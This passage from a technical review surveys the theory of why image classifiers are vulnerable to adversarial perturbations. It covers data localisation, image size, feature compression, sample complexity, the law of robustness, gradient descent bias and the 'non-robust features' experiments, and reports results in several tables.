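$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. They call such data concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", because concentration of measure has nearly the opposite implication.

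If each class is localised on a small set and these sets are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to every point within $\varepsilon$ of that class's set. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set.

Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere like those in the impossibility theorems. Points in one class are equally likely to lie at any distance up to 0.1 from a chosen point, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A hyperplane separates the two classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can change the classification of only the outermost tenth of the first class and almost none of the second. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee here, because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

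Natural images probably resemble this example more than they resemble an evenly covered sphere. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube. Pal and colleagues also cite people as a robust classifier of natural images, though nobody has been able to attack human vision directly. Certified defences are better evidence because they come with a proof that, on some images, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. They achieve useful robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The inevitability theorems cover every classifier, so a single classifier that is robust on most images shows that their conditions do not hold for that dataset and budget.

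The result shows that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, and ordinary training evidently does not find it. One possible reason is that networks assign each class a region with far more dimensions than its natural images have, as Salvatore and colleagues report.

### Larger images

Even apart from concentration, the number of dimensions alone doesn't seem to explain the fragility. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were no easier to fool on enlarged digits, which have more pixels, and Shafahi and colleagues proved that the same holds for the best possible classifier. Doubling the width of the digits doubles the L2 length of the perturbation needed, but it also doubles the L2 length of the images.

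Ordinary networks nevertheless became more fragile on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in training. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem's prediction closely. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both use images with about 3,000 values. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images affects how easily networks are fooled more than image size does.

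Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues worked in the other direction, shrinking detailed pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. One dataset showed 15 kinds of vegetable seed, another showed 30 kinds of food, and the third contained pictures from 10 image generators, where the task was to name the generator. For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures once with no defence, once with adversarial training, and once with each of two methods of cleaning the image first, which made 192 networks in all.

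For each network, they measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Even for the most robust network at each size, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the image generators from the smallest pictures to the largest. The typical change per value fell from about 4.5 levels out of 255 to 1.9 for food, and from 2.1 to less than half a level for the generators.

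The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. If a fixed L2 distance were enough at every image size, as the theorem predicts for evenly spread classes, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. It would not have fallen at all if larger pictures behaved like enlarged digits. The actual fall was between these predictions, so the L2 length of the perturbations grew, but more slowly than the L2 length of the images.

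Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether their classes were localised. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images varied most, and expressed the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. The inevitability theorem is informative only if $\pi$ times the mean squared change is greater than about $\lambda$. For every class they listed, $\lambda$ was at least 0.66, more than 2,000 times too large for a mean squared change of $10^{-4}$. It also rose with image size, so the theorem's conditions were less realistic for larger images, even though those were easier to attack. The team made 36 to 100 altered copies of each original to get enough images for these estimates, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

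Targeted attacks also became easier as the images grew. The team extended the inevitability theorem to show that if a class fills a fixed share of the cube, aiming at it adds a fixed L2 distance, however many pixels the image has. For a class that fills 1 per cent of the cube, this distance is about 1.2. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference shrank with image size.

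The team leaves the cause open. Larger pictures may contain more faint clues for a network to rely on, or the architectures may handle large inputs badly. The networks also started from weights trained on other images, and most of the datasets had only a few hundred pictures per class. The experiment varied image size but did not separate these possibilities.

### The University of Iowa result

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations for 2026, compares a neural network with the best possible classifier. It concludes that the network may tolerate perturbations only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as large, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that would be about 1/55. In February 2026, the University of Iowa announced its researchers' result as mathematical evidence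 explaining why networks are so easy to fool.

In one of its examples, each input is the sum of $d$ random vectors, each multiplied by 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of the last vector. Gao and colleagues assume that a linear network outputs exactly 1 or −1 to match the label, whatever the other signs are. Its weights must then be at right angles to all the other vectors, which leaves only one direction. The last vector has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, but its component along that direction has a length of only about 1. A perturbation of about that size can therefore flip the output, although inputs with different labels are at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ apart. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network uses only a small part of the feature that separates the classes.

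The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about exact outputs. In a simpler example, each class consists of one random point, and the network must output 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. The best classifier chooses the nearest point. Comparing distances to fixed points is a linear calculation, so a linear network with different weights could be just as robust. The theorem therefore describes a solution that training might find rather than a limit on what networks can do.

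Small experiments give the assumption some support. In 18 linear networks trained on 12-dimensional inputs, the theory predicted an average tolerance of 33 per cent of the best possible, and the measured figure was 36 per cent. For ImageNet, the group altered four photographs of English springers so that a network labelled them Afghan hounds. The changes needed were only 6 to 8 per cent of half the distance to the closest Afghan hound picture. Nobody knows whether even an ideal classifier could tolerate changes of half that distance, since a smaller change might produce a real picture of another breed.

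Even if the theory applies only to some networks, it contradicts the idea that many dimensions make every classifier fragile. In Gao and colleagues' examples, the best classifier tolerates larger perturbations as the number of dimensions grows, while the network's tolerance stays about the same.

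## Limits set by data, network size and gradient descent

Robust classifiers exist in Gao and colleagues' examples, and probably for natural photographs, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, suggest that robust learning might need too much data or computation, or that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Other theorists attribute the failure to networks that are too small, or to the kind of solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

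### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a simple example in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* to argue that a shortage of data can leave classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each input consists of $d$ measurements. Their average values are $\theta$ in one class and $-\theta$ in the other, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. Each measurement contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

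One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label (+1 or −1), uses the result as weights $w$, and classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The class patterns contribute $\theta \cdot \theta = d$ to the size of this score. The noise adds a random amount of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is a small fraction of $d$, so the sign is almost always right.

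But the weights consist mostly of noise, and an attacker can exploit that. A typical weight has a size of about $\sigma$, so, as in Goodfellow's linear argument, changing every measurement by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by about $\varepsilon\sigma d$. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constant factors, the classifier withstands the attack if

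$$\frac{\varepsilon \sigma d}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each.

This calculation covers only one way of learning, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better, whatever its architecture or computing power. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the error rate under attack is close to one half, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Their proof uses a perturbation, based on the average of the training examples, that shifts the two classes towards each other until no model trained only on those examples can tell them apart. The same perturbation works against every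 such model, which would explain transfer between architectures but does not directly explain transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. In a second case, every measurement is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier again needs many more training examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each measurement to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single training example is enough. Building such a step into MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

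Tests on photographs support the idea that robustness takes more data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all of its training images correctly, but only 47 per cent of test images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy.

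However, a shortage of data cannot explain why ordinary networks fail completely, because adversarially trained networks do far better with the same images. More data would help most with the errors that remain after adversarial training.

### Generated images and worst-case theory

Researchers usually get more data by generating images. Bartoldson and colleagues generated so many for their scaling experiments that no network trained on the same image twice, so none could improve by memorising images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) tested generated images with certified defences. For networks whose output can never change faster than their input, the gains from more images eventually shrank unless the network grew too. The lower quality of the generated images may partly explain this.

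A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 gets all its information about photographs from those 50,000 images and its own design. If its pictures improve robustness, the original images probably contain useful information that adversarial training does not extract. Schmidt's theorem concerns the number of independent examples from the true distribution, so it does not predict how much generated images will help.

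Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robustness. They prove that if a set of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With $2^d$ candidates, about $d$ examples are enough, though the search may take exponential time.

Robust learning needs about as much data as ordinary learning if the learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs. The amount depends on the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If a perfect classifier is available, ordinary learning needs about $v/e$ examples to reach an error rate of $e$. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the same number is enough for robust learning, up to a constant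 factor, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) independently proves the same bound.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains a robust classifier on each possible subset of the examples and combines the classifiers by majority vote. To bound its errors, they remove one example at a time and check whether the classifiers trained without it misclassify an attacked version of it by majority vote. If so, at least half of those classifiers are wrong there, while every classifier trained with the example is right. A classifier's pattern of errors therefore shows which examples it was not trained on. The VC dimension limits how many error patterns are possible, so at most $60v$ examples can fail this test, however large the training set is.

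This does not contradict Schmidt's theorem. Linear classifiers on 3,072 measurements have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so in the worst case, learning one takes thousands of examples with or without an attacker. In Schmidt's case, learning without an attacker takes only one example because the distribution is unusually easy.

The exact vote requires $2^n$ classifiers for $n$ examples. A random sample of subsets is enough, but its size can still grow exponentially with $v$. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would improve robustness in practice.

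### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$ gives an image a score of 1 and switches class at 0, no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can change its answer.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on this constant for any network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the noise, it is

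$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here the inputs are scaled so that typical distances between them are about 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 1.54 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Lowering this limit to 1 takes about 154 million parameters, whereas fitting the labels takes only about 50,000.

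The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. In many dimensions, concentration of measure makes a gently sloping function almost constant, so it cannot take both values on large shares of the inputs. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ substantially different functions, so one of them is likely to fit all the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this inequality gives the law.

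About $nd$ parameters are also enough for a network to fit the training data smoothly. The network can store all $n$ training inputs, each with $d$ coordinates and a label, as $n(d+1)$ numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right sign around each input. This construction does not guarantee correct answers on new images.

### Why the real requirement may be lower

The law mainly requires that the parameters not be astronomically large, that the inputs be concentrated (or a mixture of concentrated groups), and that the labels contain noise that the network fits. Without noise, a small smooth function might classify everything perfectly. CIFAR-10 has few clearly wrong labels, but Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a task, such as the last few per cent of errors, as noise.

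Images also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. If they lie on a suitably curved surface of lower dimension, the law holds with that dimension in place of $d$. A smaller surface behaves as if it had more dimensions. The table gives Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimates for MNIST and ImageNet. The lower figure for CIFAR-10 uses the 216 directions that account for 95 per cent of its variance, a crude estimate of effective dimension.

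| Dataset | Parameters using all pixel values | Parameters using effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47 million | 1–10 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 154 million | 11 million |
| ImageNet | 2.8 trillion | 10–100 billion |

In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. These sizes are closer to the lower estimate than to 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments limited perturbations by L∞ distance and measured accuracy on new images, whereas the law concerns L2 distance and the fit to training data.

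CIFAR-10 does not provide a clean test either. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with up to 316 million parameters, twice the full estimate, but none reached a robust accuracy of 75 per cent. The networks were trained on up to 100 million generated images, for which the law would require about 300 billion parameters. But the law applies only to networks that fit the noise, and a network that sees each image once may never do so.

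*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes the condition that inputs be concentrated and proves a limit of $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$, for any bounded data. Again ignoring constants, this limit requires only about 50,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, so the figure of 154 million depends heavily on the concentration condition. The paper also proves a limit of $n^{1/d}$ for every function that fits the data, however many parameters it has. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.004, which is almost no restriction.

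The law also gives little information about how easily an attacker can fool a network on typical images. A Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function could obey the law and still be flat around almost every natural image. *Does Order Matter* (2026) tries to connect the law to robustness on new data, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) develops a version for classifiers.

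Fitting every training example may make a model less robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that fitting noisy data exactly harms the robustness of models that predict a number. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the need for a huge network, and they cite experiments in which it improved robustness. Tanay and Griffin's toy classifier likewise became fragile only when it fitted its noise images.

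### Gradient descent can prefer the fragile network

Even a large network with plenty of data may end up fragile, because many different settings of the weights fit the same examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ training inputs $x_j$ at right angles to one another. Each has length $\sqrt{d}$, and half have the label $y_j = +1$ and half −1. Two networks with one ReLU unit per training input both fit the labels exactly:

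$$f_{\text{robust}}(x) = \sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{2\,x_j\cdot x}{d} - 1\right), \qquad f_{\text{fragile}}(x) = \sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{x_j\cdot x}{d}\right)$$

In the robust network, each training input activates its own unit and leaves all the others well below their thresholds. With 3,072 dimensions, no perturbation shorter than about 28 can change the answer. In the fragile network, the other units are exactly at their thresholds, so an attacker can slightly activate all 1,536 units of the opposite class at once. Their small contributions add up, and a perturbation of length 2.83 turns a score of +1 into −1, whatever the number of dimensions.

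The fragile network has smaller weights, and gradient descent tends to favour small weights. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the usual losses by scaling its weights up. Earlier theorems show that the relative sizes of the weights then approach a stationary point (a solution that small adjustments do not improve, to first order) of

$$\min_{\theta} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

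Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy these conditions also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, but in a network with a hidden layer they don't necessarily do so.

Vardi and colleagues prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, every such stationary point is fragile if the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. A single perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$, added or subtracted according to the label, changes the network's classification of all $n$ examples. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it also works on every other network of this kind trained on the same examples.

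The proof holds only for datasets of at most about $d$ examples, or about $\sqrt{d}$ if the inputs are random. In tests on random inputs with up to 1,000 dimensions, the same kind of perturbation still worked with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to larger datasets and new inputs. Their data form $k$ clusters with centres nearly at right angles, and every point in a cluster has the same label. The trained network is accurate on new inputs, but a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes most of its answers. A robust network of the same kind would withstand perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d}$.

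The perturbation is a combination of the true cluster centres, so it transfers between networks trained on different samples. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust on the same data. The fragility in this example therefore comes from training, and making the network wider does not remove it.

### Averaging features that should stay apart

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, traced how gradient descent reaches such a solution. For clusters whose centres are exactly at right angles to each other, they proved that each hidden unit learns roughly the average of all the cluster centres in its class. A robust network would give each cluster its own unit. With averaged features, an attacker can use all the centres at once to change the score, by moving an input slightly away from every centre in its class and towards every centre in the other class.

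More detailed labels can prevent this. When the group trained the network to predict each input's cluster and then combined the clusters into two classes, each unit learned a single cluster and the network became robust to perturbations of about $\sqrt{d}$. The detailed labels do not guarantee robustness, because a fragile network could also fit them, but gradient descent happens to find a robust one.

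The theorem requires the number of dimensions $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, but averaging also appeared in an experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions. For a test on photographs, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained to name all ten classes was more robust on the two-group task than one trained only on the two groups. The same was true on MNIST for telling odd digits from even ones.

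Finer labels evidently help, but CIFAR-10's usual ten labels are not enough to make ordinary networks robust. Averaging could still happen within a class, since a class such as dogs includes many breeds and poses. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that deep networks combine local features in more complicated ways, but their theorem does not cover those combinations.

Gradient descent does not always prefer a fragile solution. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Min and Vidal that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version leads to robust networks on clustered data. Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves studied a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent does approach it, but almost always extremely slowly. After $t$ steps, the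 remaining distance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\ln t}$$

Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Halving it again takes a trillion steps, and training in practice would stop long before then. This slowness also makes the theorems of Vardi and Frei less relevant to training in practice, because they describe where training ends up if it continues forever. Li, Pan and colleagues avoid the problem by proving that averaging appears after a finite number of steps.

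These theorems cover two-layer networks and data made of well-separated points or clusters. They show that ordinary training can miss a robust network that fits the data equally well, but they do not show that this happens in a deep network trained on photographs.

### When robust learning takes too much computation

Finding a robust classifier might also take too long, even when one exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task of this kind. A learner can quickly find a simple linear classifier for the task, but that classifier is fragile. With unlimited computing time, a learner could find a robust classifier from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with $d$.

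The robust clue lies in a few hidden directions, where the two classes are well separated. In every other direction the data are ordinary Gaussian noise. The distributions along the hidden directions match the averages, variances and many higher moments of that noise, so a learner that measures such statistics can detect almost no sign of those directions.

The proof applies to learners that use the data only through approximate averages, known as statistical queries. Most standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, work this way. The number of queries such a learner needs grows exponentially with $d$, even if each answer is extremely precise. But the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that the robust clues in photographs are hidden in this way. Adversarial training already finds some of them with a practical amount of computation.

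Limits on computation can also prevent an attacker from finding adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which a classifier can be more robust to an attacker with limited computation than any classifier could be to an unlimited one. Ordinary image networks don't have this protection, since projected gradient descent (PGD) finds their adversarial examples in a few steps.

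For some data, robust learning takes hardly more computation than ordinary learning. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) presents an algorithm for Gaussian inputs. It compares the algorithm with the most accurate classifier for which the probability of an input lying within any distance $r$ of the boundary is at most $Kr$. An older algorithm could match that classifier's accuracy, but its boundary might run close to many more inputs. The new algorithm comes within $e$ of that classifier's error rate and keeps the share of inputs within $r of its boundary to at most a constant times $Kr$.

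The algorithm fits a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with an extra input $a$ that stands for distance. Computing the highest and lowest values of a polynomial around each input would be intractable, so the algorithm instead requires, approximately, that

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \le \frac{\partial Q(x,a)}{\partial a}$$

Moving $x$ by some distance can then raise $Q$ by no more than increasing $a$ by the same amount would. The gap between $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$ therefore limits how much an attacker can change the score within distance $r$. The algorithm keeps this gap small on average.

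If $Kr$ is no larger than about $e$, the running time is roughly $d^{K^2/e^2}$. This nearly matches a known lower bound for learning without any robustness requirement, so robustness is not what makes the problem slow for Gaussian data. For 3,072 dimensions, $K = 1$ and $e = 0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{349}$ steps, so neither kind of learning is practical by this route. The Gaussian result does not cover Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's hard task, because that task's data only resemble a Gaussian distribution.

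## Non-robust features: are adversarial examples bugs or features?

The theorems about gradient descent treat fragility as a fault in the solution that training finds, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the data. The paper argues that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label, on new images as well as training images. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can easily reverse the faint ones.

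In the opposite view, adversarial examples are bugs, meaning that a perturbation exploits an accident in one network's weights. Suppose a perturbation makes a network label a dog as a cat. If the perturbation contains a feature, another network should be able to learn something about real cats from it, which wouldn't be possible if it only exploited a bug and had nothing to do with real cats.

### Useful features and robust ones

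Take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. One such function might measure how furry an image looks. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

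It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here inf is the lowest value an attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

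These definitions build on Tsipras and colleagues' example of one strong measurement and many weak ones. The strong measurement matches the label 95 per cent of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. An attack that changes every measurement by 0.06 lowers that usefulness only to 0.84. The scaled average of the 10,000 weak measurements has a usefulness of about 0.95, but the same attack reduces it to −0.95. Ordinary training is based only on usefulness before an attack, which is slightly higher for the fragile average.

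### A dataset rebuilt from a robust network

The first experiment tests whether changing the training images alone can make a network robust. It runs as follows:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image $x$, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same numbers for it as for $x$.
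4. Give the result the label of $x$, and repeat this for every training image.
5. Train a new network on the results in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the starting image. Since that image has no connection with the label, these patterns should not predict the label.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
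|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images, without any attacks, produced a partly robust network. The last row is a control, which shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself make a network robust. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that fragility is partly a property of the dataset.

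However, training on the rebuilt images gives much less robustness than adversarial training, and the gap widens under larger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured robust accuracy under L∞ attacks. The new network scored 42.2 per cent at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 61.6 per cent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at about 19 per cent for an L2 budget of 0.5, and about 12 per cent at 4/255.

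To find out what had gone wrong, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the images again, this time matching the last hidden layer of the new network. The results looked like images rebuilt from an ordinary network, so the new network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features. Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a network will compute from it. This weakens the first experiment as evidence that the data cause adversarial vulnerability, because networks can compute both robust and non-robust features from the same rebuilt images.

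### Correct answers from wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether perturbations contain information about their target classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They used 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the image as the target, then replaced the image's label with the target. A photograph that still plainly shows a cat might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

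They chose the targets in two ways. Random relabelling gives each image a random target class. Fixed relabelling gives each image the class after its own on the list, so the target for every cat is "deer" and the target for every deer is "dog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and insects.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
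|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Both networks did far better, even though nearly every training image looked mislabelled to a person. Crawford and colleagues obtained similar scores of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent on CIFAR-10.

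Fixed relabelling is the harder test because the visible content of the images is misleading. A network could fit the training set by learning that cat shapes mean "deer", in which case it would label real cats as deer, or by learning the faint deer pattern that the attack had added. The new network gave 43.7 per cent of test images their correct label and only 16.2 per cent the next label on the list, so it relied mainly on the faint patterns.

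The result reversed when the group computed the perturbations on a robust network, one that such small changes rarely fool. The new network gave the correct label to 5.8 per cent of test images and the shifted label to 65.5 per cent.

### Robust clues that leak in

Random relabelling can leave robust features weakly correlated with the new labels, as the original team illustrate in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half the images labelled "cat" are real cats with a value of 1.1, and half are dogs with a value of −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network could therefore learn the real classes from this feature.

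Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. The classifier could use only ten features, all taken from a robust linear model. With random relabelling it scored 23.5 per cent on the real test set, well above guessing, and more complex robust features might leak more. With fixed relabelling it scored 6.81 per cent, so Goh found no sign of leakage there. (Goh compares the first figure with a total of 88 per cent, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent.)

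The simple averaging classifier from Schmidt and colleagues' example shows why the two versions differ. Its weights are the average of $y\,x$ over the training images, which we can call $\mu$. The attacker moves each image a distance $\varepsilon$ towards its new label $t$, so $x' = x + \varepsilon\, t\, \mu/\|\mu\|$. A second averaging classifier, trained on the new images and labels, has the weights

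$$\frac{1}{n}\sum t\,x' = \frac{1}{n}\sum t\,x + \varepsilon \frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}$$

With random labels, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows. The second classifier therefore recovers the direction of $\mu$ whether or not it is robust. With two classes and fixed relabelling, $t = -y$, so the first term is $-\mu$ and the weights become

$$\left(\varepsilon - \|\mu\|\right)\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}$$

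They point in the right direction only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\|\mu\|$. An attack can reverse the feature under the same condition, because the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ along this direction is proportional to $\|\mu\|$ and the attack subtracts an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. In this simple case, a classifier can learn the real classes from fixed relabelling only if the feature is non-robust.

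The loophole also affects later work that used only random labels. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks scored 59.24 per cent on tissue slides, where guessing scores 11 per cent, and 81.62 per cent on chest X-rays, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Perturbations evidently contain information about medical classes too, but some of it may come from robust features.

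### Why the same attack would fool many networks

If the faint patterns belong to the data, networks trained on different samples of the same data should learn many of the same patterns. A perturbation that reverses a shared pattern would then fool all of them. This would explain the transfer Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which overfitting does not explain well.

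Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the images with fixed relabelling, which were made using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the real classes best from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made against the ResNet-50. But five is a small sample, and an architecture that resembled the ResNet-50 in some other way could have scored highly on both measures.

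The account also predicts that other networks will often give the label the attacker chose, because the perturbation contains evidence for that class. When Liu and colleagues attacked single networks on ImageNet, other networks almost never gave the chosen label. On CIFAR-10, networks with the same architecture as the attacked one give it much more often.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained for the same task. The attack minimises the sum of two losses:

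$$\min_{\delta} \; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target label $t$. The second keeps ten other networks, trained from different random weights, predicting the correct label $y$. Nakkiran tested the attacks on a separate, newly trained network, then used them to repeat the experiment with fixed relabelling. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the budgets were 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2.

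| Attack | Fools its source | Gives the chosen label on a new network | Relearning: correct labels | Relearning: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
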